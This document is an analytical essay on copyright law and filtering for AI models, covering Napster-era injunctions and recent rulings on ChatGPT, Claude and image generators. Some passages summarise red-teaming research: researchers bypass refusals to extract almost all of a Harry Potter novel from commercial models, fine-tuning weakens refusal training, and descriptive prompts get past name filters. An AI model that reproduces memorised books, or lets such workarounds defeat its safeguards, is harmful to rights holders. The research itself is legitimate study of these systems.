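On October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal trial court in Manhattan refused to dismiss authors' claim that OpenAI had infringed their novels through ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had argued that the answers were not similar enough to the books. The answers at issue contained no copied passage that a filter could match.

Stein relied on two answers about George R.R. Martin's novels, one of them a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), he thought the summary conveyed the feel of the novel "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". He concluded that a jury could find it substantially similar under the stricter test, which disregards stock themes and abstract ideas, and he would have concluded the same under the ordinary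 test.

The other answer was an outline for a sequel that Martin never wrote. Winter Is Coming's *George R.R. Martin's copyright infringement lawsuit against OpenAI gains ground* reports that ChatGPT titled the sequel "A Dance With Shadows" and invented a Lady Elara, a distant relative of the Targaryens, a noble family in the books. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that Stein thought a jury could find this outline similar too, because it used Martin's setting, plot and characters. Much of the outline's story was new, so even a complete copy of Martin's novels would have contained no equivalent passage.

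In an earlier case, Stein had found that summaries of New York Times articles were not substantially similar to the articles. He distinguished those summaries because they repeated facts, which nobody owns, and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025) notes that he also did not rule on the authors' other examples, most of which were much less detailed. A two-line description of a novel is presumably safe and a full retelling may not be, but the ruling sets no length or number of plot points as the dividing line.

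The ruling is also provisional, because Stein decided only that a jury could find infringement and left fair use for later. The parties were still disputing fair use in October 2026, when the Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, filed a brief opposing the defendants' motions for judgment without a trial.

Exact matching would be little help against either of the Martin answers. It might find a few names, but those appear in every review of the books. Comparing meanings looks more promising. *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of copyright defences for language models, does this with embeddings. It first measured how similar unrelated passages were by comparing 500 passages from its test collection with 500 from a neutral one. The average similarity was about 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.095. It then set its threshold at 0.625, which is 3.09 standard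 deviations above the average. If such scores follow a bell curve, about one unrelated pair in a thousand will exceed that threshold.

That is a sensible way to avoid an arbitrary threshold, but unrelated passages are easy to distinguish. A review, a study guide and a retelling of *A Game of Thrones* all describe the same events, so their embeddings may be close to the novel's. A low threshold would block the study guide, and a high one might miss the invented sequel. *CopyShield* presents its threshold as a screen for unusual overlap, not a legal test.

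*ISACL* (2025) tried instead to predict copying from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, as it processed a text. The predictions were less accurate for paraphrased characters and events than for literal copying.

A language model can make a more detailed comparison. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes a system in which a model compares a book with an output on several points, including plot, characters, scenes and narrative voice, and rates the similarity of each on a five-level scale. Other parts of the system check for exceptions in EU law, such as parody and quotation. To test it, the researchers further trained small Llama models on translated historical Dutch literature. The similarity scores rose, as they should if the measure is useful.

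But the scores were already noticeable before that training. Two writers can independently use a distant narrator or a slow opening, and a filter based on these scores might treat that as copying. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to establish how the scores relate to infringement. They also cite an earlier tool whose ratings of plots and characters had a correlation of between 0.72 and 0.85 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is fairly close, but the people were rating how similar the stories were, not whether one infringed another.

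Current language models could probably list every event that the *Game of Thrones* summary shares with the novel. Deciding how many shared events are too many is harder. Stein left that decision to a jury, and two juries might disagree. Without an agreed set of right answers, nobody can calculate a meaningful error rate for a filter that makes the decision automatically.

### Melody and style

Melody is somewhat easier to define than plot. *MelodySim* (2025) cites an analysis of 17 music lawsuits in which melody mattered most, followed by the overall impression. A computer can extract the notes of a melody and compare them, but it has to recognise the tune even when the instruments, tempo, key or singer change.

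Koutsikos and colleagues tested how well this works on AI-generated music. They took extracts from songs in 70 real plagiarism disputes and had three open music generators rework them, using the original audio as a guide and a text prompt for an unrelated style. Including the human imitations and the altered originals, the software had 350,654 pairs to classify, about a third of which were supposed to match.

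The researchers used an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each extract. The simple method added up the differences between two embeddings and flagged the pair if the total was small enough. The better method was a classifier that they had trained to consider many of the differences separately. "Precision" in these results is the percentage of flagged pairs that really were matches:

| Version of the original song | Caught by the simple method | Precision | Caught by the classifier | Precision |
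|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same recording, altered pitch or tempo | 95.2% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 87.2% |
| Alleged human plagiarism | 30.6% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| AI reworking | 15.0% | 84.3% | 56.5% | 75.1% |
| AI reworking, altered pitch or tempo | 10.3% | 79.0% | 50.0% | 72.0% |

The classifier was far better at detecting AI reworkings, but it still missed more than 40% of them, and a quarter of its alarms were false. On a real service, a much smaller share of songs would match any given original, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

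The figures could also be too pessimistic. The researchers counted every reworking as a match because they had made it from an original, but some may have drifted so far that no listener would hear the connection, and missing those would be correct. Suno and Udio did not offer the controls that the experiment needed, so the results do not directly cover the services that most record companies worry about.

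The researchers also found that such tests can mislead. One early classifier used only five markers recording whether the extracts contained usable singing. It scored almost as well as a classifier that also used musical features, because the presence of singing happened to reveal how an extract had been made. The researchers removed the markers. With such markers left in, a detector can score well in a laboratory by learning how the test was put together, which is useless on a real service.

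Koutsikos and colleagues recommend their system for flagging songs for an expert to examine. That seems right, since an automatic filter would block too many lawful songs and miss too many infringing ones. Other measures have the same limitation. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) discusses MiRA, a set of four measures for detecting copying in AI-generated music, and notes that nobody has yet checked it against human judgments of the various musical features.

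Copyright generally does not protect style alone, so a model can write in Martin's grim tone, or produce a song that sounds like 1980s synth-pop, without infringing copyright. Scharrenberg and Sun argue that stylistic choices can count toward infringement under EU law, but a filter that blocked outputs for style alone would mostly stop lawful imitation, and improving its recognition of styles would only lead it to block more outputs wrongly.

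## Choosing where in an AI system to block

Napster could check for a song in the list of files a user sent when logging on and in the results of a search. An AI provider has at least six places to check. Suppose a subscriber asks an image service to "draw a famous film robot", and it draws C-3PO, the gold robot from the *Star Wars* films. The provider could have prevented this months earlier, when it chose the training pictures, or in the last second before the picture appeared.

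The times in this table are rough, and they assume that the provider runs the model on its own computers.

| Where the provider blocks | Time needed to cover a new work | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training material | Months, until the next model | Worse or more expensive training material | Copies and quotations from other sources |
| Trained model (unlearning) | Hours or days, plus testing | Damage to other abilities | The material is hidden but still there |
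| Model's habits (refusal) | Days or weeks | Refusing lawful requests | Some requests still get through |
| Prompt | Minutes | Blocking lawful uses of a name | Descriptions that don't use the name |
| Output | Minutes, with a reference copy | Checking every output | Altered or borderline copies |
| Published items | Minutes per item | Staff to handle complaints | The model makes another one |

### Leaving works out of training

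Before training an image model, a developer can search the captions for "C-3PO", compare the pictures with reference images, and delete whatever matches. A model trained without any images of the robot should not be able to generate one, except by accident or from a very detailed description.

This is possible but costly. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic could have trained its language models without any books, but would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers and electricity to make up for them. Getty Images, a picture agency, trained its own image generator on a library of licensed stock pictures, according to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Few developers own a library like Getty's.

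Leaving works out of the training data is also the slowest method. If a studio sends its notice after the model is finished, the developer has to train a new model.

Models also do not always memorise the works they are trained on. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They went through each book in overlapping passages and calculated how likely a model was to produce the next 50 tokens exactly. A model is unlikely to do this by luck. Even one that gave every correct token a 90% probability would get all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts, since 0.9<sup>50</sup> is about 0.005.

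The results varied widely. This table shows the share of each of two novels that lay within passages a model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

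Llama 3.1 70B had hardly memorised *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its Llama models. But it had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that the researchers could get it to reproduce nearly the whole book. An average doesn't reveal such cases, since the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from Books3 but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

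A developer worried about verbatim copying could therefore concentrate on the few works its model has memorised, which are probably famous ones that many websites copy and quote. If it instead removed every book listed in copyright owners' notices from the training material, most of those books would be ones the model would never have reproduced word for word.

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether Phi 4, a model that Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could reproduce only four short stretches, all famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Excluding whole books had kept the model from reproducing Coates's own prose, but not quotations that appear all over the internet.

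C-3PO is more like the Obama speech. A developer could leave every *Star Wars* film out of the training material and still have thousands of pictures of the robot on posters, lunch boxes and fan sites. Whatever the training material contained, a subscriber who uploads a film supplies the robot directly.

### Removing works from a trained model

Unlearning is an attempt to remove something a finished model has learned without training a new one. A common method reverses ordinary training. The developer runs the unwanted text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model is less likely to produce it. Meanwhile, the developer continues training on other material so that the model keeps its general abilities.

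Making a trained model forget specific works can take very little computing. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft reported that they had made a small Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books in about one hour on a single graphics processor. The original training had taken more than 184,000 such hours. The model's scores on standard tests barely changed.

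Later tests were less encouraging. MUSE, a 2024 benchmark by Weijia Shi and colleagues, compared eight unlearning methods on Harry Potter books and news articles. Most of the methods reduced verbatim copying, but they often made the model worse at other things, and they worked poorly for large removals or successive requests. Napster faced both kinds of demand, since copyright owners sent it notices for hundreds of thousands of works over several months.

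The forgetting may also be superficial. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. They retained 83% after the researchers rounded the parameters to four bits, which developers routinely do to save memory. The unlearning had apparently changed the parameters so little that rounding undid most of it.

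These experiments used small models, and newer methods may do better. But the Munich orders cover copies inside the model as well as answers to users, so a developer under a similar order would need to show that the works were gone, not just harder to extract. That is difficult to prove, because a failure to recover a text may only mean that nobody has found the right method.

### Training the model to refuse

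Developers can instead leave the material in the model and train the model not to repeat it. They show the model many requests for copyrighted text along with suitable refusals, and adjust its parameters until it usually refuses. This takes far less computing than the original training, but it produces a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so the model may refuse one request and comply with a similar one.

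Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested how well four commercial models kept books from coming out. They worked through the companies' programming interfaces in August and September 2025. Their measure counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

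| Model | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 was much harder to get started and refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude also refused at first, but once the researchers got past the refusal, it reproduced almost all of this book and of *1984*. The figures come from single runs with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards.

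*Harry Potter* was also an extreme case. The researchers tried 11 books still under copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. The method failed on all four models for one romance novel, *The Duchess War*. It also failed, as expected, for a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained. All four models are now old, and the companies have had time to improve their defences. On December 9, 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies, the method still worked on some systems.

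Cost also matters, because anyone can buy a Harry Potter novel for much less than $120. The Gemini result is more worrying for publishers as a substitute for buying the book, because it cost less than a paperback and required no trickery. It may also matter more to a court that follows the Munich distinction between simple requests and provoked ones.

Refusals can weaken when customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), which some companies sell as a service. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier, and cites an experiment that recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT this way.

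Researchers dispute how much memorised text fine-tuning brings out. The 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that this figure adds up matches as short as five words, when researchers normally require about 37, and collects them from roughly 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The prompts also gave the models information about each passage, so a model could have produced some matches without remembering the book. In 24 of the paper's 243 tests, its method gave a memorisation figure of between 20% and 51% of a book, although no single answer matched its intended passage for more than 20 words.

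Cooper helped develop a competing measure, but these objections are easy to check and seem right. They don't affect the paper's longest passage, about 460 consecutive words, which is far too long to be a coincidence. Fine-tuning can evidently partly undo refusal training, but the 85–90% figure is not good evidence that it can make a model reproduce most of a book. Cooper wrote the critique after people involved in copyright lawsuits asked about using the paper as evidence.

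### Checking or rewriting the prompt

A prompt filter examines the request before the model starts. The simplest kind looks for names on a list, and the provider can add a name in minutes. Blocking at this stage also saves the expense of generating a picture. But this kind of filter misses requests that contain no listed name, such as "draw a famous film robot."

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with 50 popular characters, including Mario, Batman and Elsa. The main model tested, Playground v2.5, produced about 30 of the characters when the prompt named them, and 24 when the prompt described them in about 60 words without the name. Two ordinary words were enough to produce Mario. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named Mario or Batman, but drew both characters from descriptions.

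A filter on character names was more effective against misspellings than Napster's filter was. A misspelled song title got past Napster's filter and still led to the song, but most of the misspelled names that He and colleagues tried didn't produce the character, because the models hadn't learned the misspellings. Newer image models interpret language much better, so this advantage has probably shrunk.

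The researchers also tried two ways of changing a request instead of refusing it. In one, a language model rewrote the prompt to be more general, which cut the number of recognisable characters from about 30 to 14. Rewriting often failed because the new prompt was still too specific. One rewritten prompt left out Mario's name but described his face and clothes in such detail that it identified him almost as well as the original.

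The other method was a negative prompt, a list of things for the image model to avoid, such as a character's name and typical features. Used alone, it reduced the number only to about 21. The two methods together reduced it to about 4, and the pictures still matched the general request as well as before. The combination was less effective on a video model, where it reduced the number from 28 to 11.

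These numbers are approximate, because another AI model did the counting and agreed with human judges about 82% of the time. More importantly, the researchers told the system which character to avoid. A real service would have to work that out from the prompt, and "a famous film robot" could mean several characters. The image generators in the study are obsolete, but Hoag and colleagues found the same problem when they tested newer ones in 2026.

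### The prompts that Stability AI blocked

Blocking prompts helped to end part of Getty Images' London lawsuit against Stability AI, the British company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty claimed, among other things, that the model's pictures copied its photographs, but it dropped this claim near the end of the trial in June 2025. The High Court of Justice recorded that Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, and that Getty had therefore "substantially achieved" what it could have won.

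The block may have been too narrow to count as a success for filtering. Mondaq's *A win for AI developers Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Getty was relying on only 13 examples when the trial began. Taylor Wessing (2025) point out that the block applied to the current versions Stability ran in the cloud, and that it would not be much of a victory for Getty if it covered only the prompts for those 13 examples. If it was that narrow, it resembled Napster's second filter, which stopped only exact file names. The block also could not affect people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion and ran it themselves.

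Getty also had other reasons to drop several of its claims. Stability disputed who owned the pictures, and Getty said in a letter that its decision reflected what witnesses had said at the trial. In a later ruling, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith dismissed the abandoned claims and required the order to mention that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them. The case is therefore evidence that a provider can block particular prompts quickly and that an owner may accept this, but it doesn't show whether the block would have worked on reworded prompts.

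### Checking the output

An output filter examines the finished picture or text before the user receives it, so it can catch C-3PO even if the prompt mentioned only a film robot. How well it recognises him depends on the methods and reference copies discussed earlier. The provider has to pay to check every output, and to generate pictures that it may then discard. Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so a filter must either delay the words briefly or interrupt an answer that the user has already begun to read.

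The most favorable judicial comment on such filters comes from Alsup's ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors had sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. But he noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users "to ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users". He compared this to Google Books, which lets people search whole books but limits how much of each they can read. Because of the software, Alsup could treat the training separately from any copying in Claude's answers, and he held that the training was fair use.

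The authors had not claimed that Claude gave anyone infringing copies of their books, so neither side had to show how often the filters failed. Alsup said the authors could bring a different case if infringing outputs ever appeared. *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, the US Copyright Office's summary of the decision, repeats the point about the software, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding that the filters worked. Judge Patel, by contrast, had weeks of competing evidence about how many songs got past Napster's filters.

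Two months after Alsup's ruling, Ahmed and colleagues began the experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of two copyrighted novels. Given that result, nobody should cite *Bartz* as proof that an output filter can stop all infringing text. Alsup may still have been right about the three authors' books, which the researchers did not test. The researchers also had to bypass safeguards, and the programming interface they used may not have had the same filters as the Claude service Alsup described.

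A provider can use a prompt filter and an output filter together. If the first misses 20% of infringing requests and the second misses 10%, only 2% get through, assuming the second filter works as well on requests that got past the first as it does on others. But both filters are likely to miss an obscure character. Wrongful blocks also add up, since a lawful request has to pass both filters.

### Removing published pictures

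Some services display their users' pictures in a public gallery. If a picture of C-3PO appears there, the provider can delete it as soon as someone reports it, and use a fingerprint to stop anyone from posting it again. This takes little work, like removing a file name from Napster's index, and it is accurate because a person can look at the picture before deciding.

Removing infringing images from its own gallery is the easiest duty for a provider to meet. In *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), Disney and Universal allege that Midjourney's gallery, the Explore page, displayed hundreds, if not thousands, of infringing images, and that Midjourney did not remove them after receiving the studios' letters. If that is true, the difficulty of recognizing infringement is a poor excuse, at least for the images the studios had identified. But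 deleting images from the gallery does not remove copies that people have already downloaded, or stop the model from generating the same character again.

### Does a nudity filter prove that a provider can block characters?

Besides deletions, the studios ask the court to order Midjourney to adopt measures against infringing pictures. They suggest rejecting prompts that ask for their characters and screening pictures before subscribers see them. *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, notes that such an order could matter even if courts decide that training on copyrighted works is lawful.

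Disney and Universal give two reasons to think Midjourney could do this. Other AI services already screen prompts and pictures for infringement, and Midjourney itself blocks requests for nudity and violence, telling the user that its "AI Moderator" is unsure about the prompt. The studios conclude that Midjourney has the tools and has chosen not to use them for copyright. They add that Midjourney only briefly acknowledged Disney's letter and did not answer Universal's.

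Midjourney replies that it cannot tell infringing users from those with legitimate reasons. Its claim is that finding C-3PO in a picture doesn't settle whether the picture is lawful, not really that the company can't find him.

The nudity filter is strong evidence that Midjourney can supervise its service, as vicarious liability requires. It also weakens any argument that Midjourney would have to rebuild its system to add a check, and it shows that the company tolerates some mistakes. (Its own message warns the user that the moderation "might have gotten confused".)

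It is much weaker evidence that the check would be accurate. A filter can usually recognise nudity from the picture alone. To recognise infringement, it needs a reference for the character, and someone has to know whether the user has a licence and whether the picture is a parody. Midjourney can also define nudity as broadly as it likes, since it is enforcing its own rules. Blocking a lawful picture of a marble statue would annoy a customer, but it wouldn't misjudge anyone's legal rights.

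The example of other services has a similar limitation. DALL·E 3 refuses to draw Mario by name but draws him from a description, which shows both that a provider can block named requests and how much such a filter can miss. In their complaint, the studios describe rivals' measures as reasonable and readily available but do not say how often they fail.

The comparison with nudity is therefore most convincing for a short list of famous characters. A studio can supply pictures of C-3PO and a list of licensed users, and a service that can block requests for gore can presumably block requests for the character. The comparison is least convincing for lookalikes and obscure characters, because having a place to put the filter does not solve the difficulty of blocking them.

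An image service, unlike Napster, can also replace what it blocks. When Napster wrongly blocked a song, the user got nothing, and another song was no substitute. A subscriber who asked for "a famous film robot" may be content with a different robot, so the service can discard a picture of C-3PO and generate another image. A study by He and colleagues found that steering a model away from a character usually still gave users the kind of figure they had asked for. For such requests, a provider can use a fairly cautious filter, because a mistake delays the user by only a few seconds. A mistake does more harm to someone with a lawful reason to want C-3PO in particular, such as a cartoonist making fun of the films.

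## Setting the permitted error rate

Any filter will miss some infringing material and block some lawful material, so a court that orders filtering has to decide how many of these errors to accept. In July 2001, Judge Patel decided that Napster could not miss any of the songs it had been told to block. Later courts and lawmakers have tolerated more misses and been more concerned about wrongful blocks, which could greatly outnumber misses on a large AI service.

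### The hearing of July 11, 2001

Napster had kept file transfers off since the beginning of July while it corrected the databases behind its new fingerprint filter. On July 11, its lawyers told Patel in a closed session that the filter was ready. Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* reports that Napster claimed a blocking rate of 99.4%. Napster's lawyer Steven Cohen said music industry monitors had found only 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files, an error rate of 0.02%. He said the engineers had told him "you'll never get to a zero because that would assume human perfection".

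Russell Frackman, a lawyer for the music industry, complained that even one unauthorised song could reach millions of people. Patel sided with him and ordered Napster to keep file transfers disabled. In remarks the Ninth Circuit later quoted, she asked for a "sufficient percentage" of success, then said Napster had to make every effort, and finally told the company that "the standard is, to get it down to zero".

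She had applied a similar test at a hearing on April 10. *Judge orders Napster to stay offline* (Hansen and Bowman, 2001) reports that she called Napster's filtering "disgraceful" and told the company to block any song that people could find by searching. Under that test, Napster failed if a search turned up even one copy, however many others the company had blocked.

Frackman said afterward that the ruling was also a message to other companies. CBS News' *Napster Still Offline* quotes him: "It's not enough to say we're trying and it can't be done." Harris (2001), in *Judge orders Napster off-line*, quotes another copyright lawyer, Allen Baden, who called Napster's figure of more than 99% "a sort of damning admission" that the system was not finished. If the permitted error rate was zero, Baden was right, because any honest figure below 100% proved that Napster was still breaking the order.

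### What the two figures measured

The 99.4% and 0.02% figures cannot describe the same error rate. A filter that is 99.4% effective misses 0.6%, and 0.6% of 950,000 is 5,700, about 33 times the number of titles the monitors found.

Napster probably calculated the two percentages from different totals. In a statement that day, Napster (2001) said its system was over 99% effective in "identifying and screening out noticed works". This suggests that it started with the material it was supposed to block and counted how much the filter had stopped. The 0.02% is the share of all files examined that should not have been there.

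Suppose that users offer 10,000 files, of which 1,000 contain noticed works. If the filter stops 994 of those and nothing else, it has caught 99.4% of what it should. That leaves 9,006 files on the service, of which the 6 infringing ones make up only 0.07%. The 0.07% figure depends on the number of lawful files as well as on the filter, so it would fall if users shared more lawful music, even if the filter did not improve.

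It is still unclear exactly what the 99.4% counted. Napster's statement refers to works, whereas Harris reports that the company expected to block more than 99% of infringing files. The difference matters:

- If Napster was counting works, a miss rate of 0.6% would have left about 4,800 of the 800,000 noticed works available.
- If it was counting files, almost every popular song might have remained available. Take a song with 1,000 copies on the service and a 99.4% chance of stopping each one. About six copies get through, and the chance that at least one does is 99.8%.

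The second calculation assumes each copy had an independent chance of getting past the filter, but many copies on Napster were identical, and a filter would treat identical copies alike. Even so, it shows why the record companies were unimpressed by a figure that sounds excellent, since a user needed only one copy.

The figure of 174 is also uncertain. Several users may have been sharing the same title, in which case more than 174 files were infringing. The monitors could have overlooked others.

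### "Everything feasible" and zero

Napster appealed. A week after the hearing, the Ninth Circuit suspended Patel's order, as HITS Daily Double reported, but Napster never resumed its free service. In March 2002, the court rejected Napster's complaint that Patel had invented a "zero tolerance" standard. It explained that the standard applied only to works the plaintiffs had properly notified Napster about, not to every song they owned. Napster had to "do everything feasible" to stop infringement of those works.

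The court approved the switch to fingerprinting and held that Patel could change her order during an appeal, because the procedural rules let a trial judge keep supervising an injunction in the meantime. It also upheld the shutdown, but it reviewed that decision only for abuse of discretion, so it did not have to decide whether it would have set the permitted error rate at zero itself.

The court treated "everything feasible" as an explanation of "zero", but they are different standards. A single missed song violates a standard of zero, even if nobody could have caught it. A provider required to do everything feasible would still comply in that case, because that standard judges its effort rather than the result.

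The two standards lead to the same order as long as the filter can be improved, and Patel had found that Napster's could. They differ once the provider can make no further improvements. Napster said it had almost reached that point, because the few works still getting through had incorrect identifying information or faulty notices. If so, better software would not have caught them, and Napster may not have received proper notice of some. The Ninth Circuit did not discuss this claim in its opinion. It relied both on Patel's finding that more could be done and on the fact that some works Napster had been notified about were still getting through, although only the finding would justify a shutdown under a standard of effort.

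"Everything feasible" is also an incomplete standard. A company can always keep out every infringing file by blocking everything, so the standard means little without a limit on how much lawful material the company may block. Neither Patel's remarks nor the appeal ruling set one. By the end of June, Napster's new software was blocking nearly everything, including lawful music. Such a filter will miss very little, which makes the 99.4% less impressive as engineering. The published accounts of the hearing give no figure for the lawful files that Napster blocked.

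### The Grokster injunction

Six years later, in *Grokster*, a federal judge in California refused to order a perfect filter. The Supreme Court had sent the case back to the trial court in 2005, and the only remaining defendant was StreamCast, which distributed a file-sharing program called Morpheus and had tried to attract Napster's former users.

The record companies and film studios wanted StreamCast barred from distributing Morpheus until it could "exhaustively" prevent infringement. Wilson (2007), in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, found that no known filter could do this. The plaintiffs' witnesses did not promise 100%, and Audible Magic, the fingerprinting company, claimed only "well over 99%". The plaintiffs also admitted that searching for keywords might be the only way to catch songs leaked before release. Requiring a perfect filter would therefore amount to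 banning Morpheus, which had lawful uses that the plaintiffs had no right to control.

Wilson instead required StreamCast to use "the most effective means available" to reduce infringement while preserving lawful uses as far as feasible. He added several conditions:

- The plaintiffs had to give notice of each work, including some evidence that a file containing it was available through Morpheus.
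- Cost was a minor consideration. It might decide between two equally effective filters, but StreamCast could not choose a worse one to save money.
- The court could change the requirements as filters improved, and could consider demanding 100% if that ever became possible.

This standard is close to the Ninth Circuit's "everything feasible", with the important addition of lawful uses. Wilson was in some ways gentler with StreamCast than Patel had been with Napster, although he had already found StreamCast liable and Napster had never gone to trial. One reason was that Morpheus had no central index. Its users could have kept sharing files even if StreamCast had closed, so Wilson thought a filtered version might protect the plaintiffs better than a shutdown.

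StreamCast said it could not afford the best commercial filters. David Woods, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US court demands stronger copyright filters for Morpheus*, therefore thought the order might still have the same effect as the ban the plaintiffs had requested.

StreamCast's evidence also shows the limits of a single percentage. The company said the filtered versions of Morpheus blocked 92.5% of copyrighted audio and video files. But only about a third of downloading sessions used a filtered version. If users attempted infringing downloads equally often in the other sessions, the filter stopped about 31% of all attempts.

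The plaintiffs also found that they could still download every song in the Billboard Top 40. StreamCast had copied its list of artists from the RIAA's website, and later realised that the list included only artists with gold or platinum records. For films and television, it eventually disabled every video longer than ten minutes. That rule would catch most pirated films, along with any lecture or home movie of that length.

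### Best efforts in the European Union

The European Union gives much more weight to wrongful blocks. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive makes platforms such as YouTube liable for what users upload without permission. A platform can avoid liability if it has made "best efforts" to get a licence and to keep out works that their owners have identified, judged by high professional standards in the industry. It must also remove infringing items promptly after a notice and make best efforts to stop them from returning. The effort required depends partly on the platform's size and the cost of suitable tools, so a small site need not do as much as YouTube.

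The directive also requires that these efforts not prevent people from uploading lawful material, including quotations and parodies. Platforms must therefore try to stop infringing uploads but must succeed in allowing lawful ones, which is almost the reverse of what Patel required of Napster.

Poland challenged Article 17, arguing that platforms could comply only by filtering everything and would block lawful speech. In April 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted much of Poland's premise but upheld the article because of its safeguards for users, in *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022). According to The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), the court noted that platforms currently seemed to have no alternative to automatic recognition tools. In its press release, the court said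 that the safeguards exclude measures that block lawful content at upload, and warned against a filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content".

The court evidently did not expect perfection, although a ban on blocking lawful uploads, taken literally, is another zero-error standard and no more attainable than Patel's. The judgment, as published by IPPT, discusses what happens when platforms "nonetheless erroneously or unjustifiably block lawful content". Users can complain, and the platform must have a person review the decision. The court did not say how many such mistakes would make a filter inadequate.

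It did rule out requiring a platform to block material when the platform would have to assess independently whether that material is unlawful. A filter can recognise an unaltered recording without such an assessment, but it could hardly determine whether ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* took too much of the novel, since even an American judge left that question to a jury.

Article 17 covers platforms that give the public access to users' uploads. It might cover a gallery of AI-generated pictures, but it probably doesn't cover pictures that an AI service delivers privately to one subscriber. Lawmakers could still follow the ruling's example when writing rules for those private pictures.

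### The best available technology

In *The Best Available Technology Standard* (2011), the law professors Lital Helman and Gideon Parchomovsky avoided setting a percentage by proposing a safe harbour for websites that used the best filtering technology available. They expected this to give websites more certainty, reduce lawsuits and encourage companies to compete to make better filters. Wilson's order required much the same technology, but only from a company he had already found liable. Under the professors' proposal, a website could adopt the technology in advance and know it was protected, even if some infringing material got through.

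Katyal and Schultz (2016) replied by citing the computer scientist Edward Felten's remark that lawyers put too much faith in technical solutions and technologists put too much faith in legal ones. They thought the proposal raised more questions than it answered, starting with whether it would protect innovation.

It is also hard to say which filter is best, because filters can both miss infringing pictures and flag lawful ones. In the *CopyJudge* experiment with cartoon characters, comparing pixels caught every infringing picture but also flagged nearly all the others. GPT-4o missed a few infringing pictures and flagged none of the others. A studio that cared only about missed pictures would choose the pixel comparison, which is useless for any other purpose. Whoever certifies the best technology has to decide how many lawful pictures are worth blocking to stop one more infringing one.

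### A billion outputs a day

That trade-off becomes much harsher when infringement is rare. Suppose an AI service produces 1 billion outputs a day, of which 1 in 10,000 infringes copyright. Its filter catches 99.4% of the infringing outputs, the rate Napster claimed, and blocks 0.1% of the lawful ones.

The service produces 100,000 infringing outputs and 999,900,000 lawful ones. The filter catches 99,400 of the infringing outputs and misses 600, but it also blocks 999,900 lawful ones. Only about 9% of the roughly 1.1 million blocked outputs infringe.

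The filter wrongly blocks only one lawful output in a thousand, but there are 9,999 lawful outputs for every infringing one, so it blocks about ten lawful outputs for every infringing output generated. Statisticians call the share of infringing outputs the base rate, and ignoring it is a common mistake in judging tests for anything rare.

The next table changes one number at a time by a factor of ten and leaves the rest alone.

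| Change | Missed items a day | Wrongful blocks a day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 999,900 | 9.0% |
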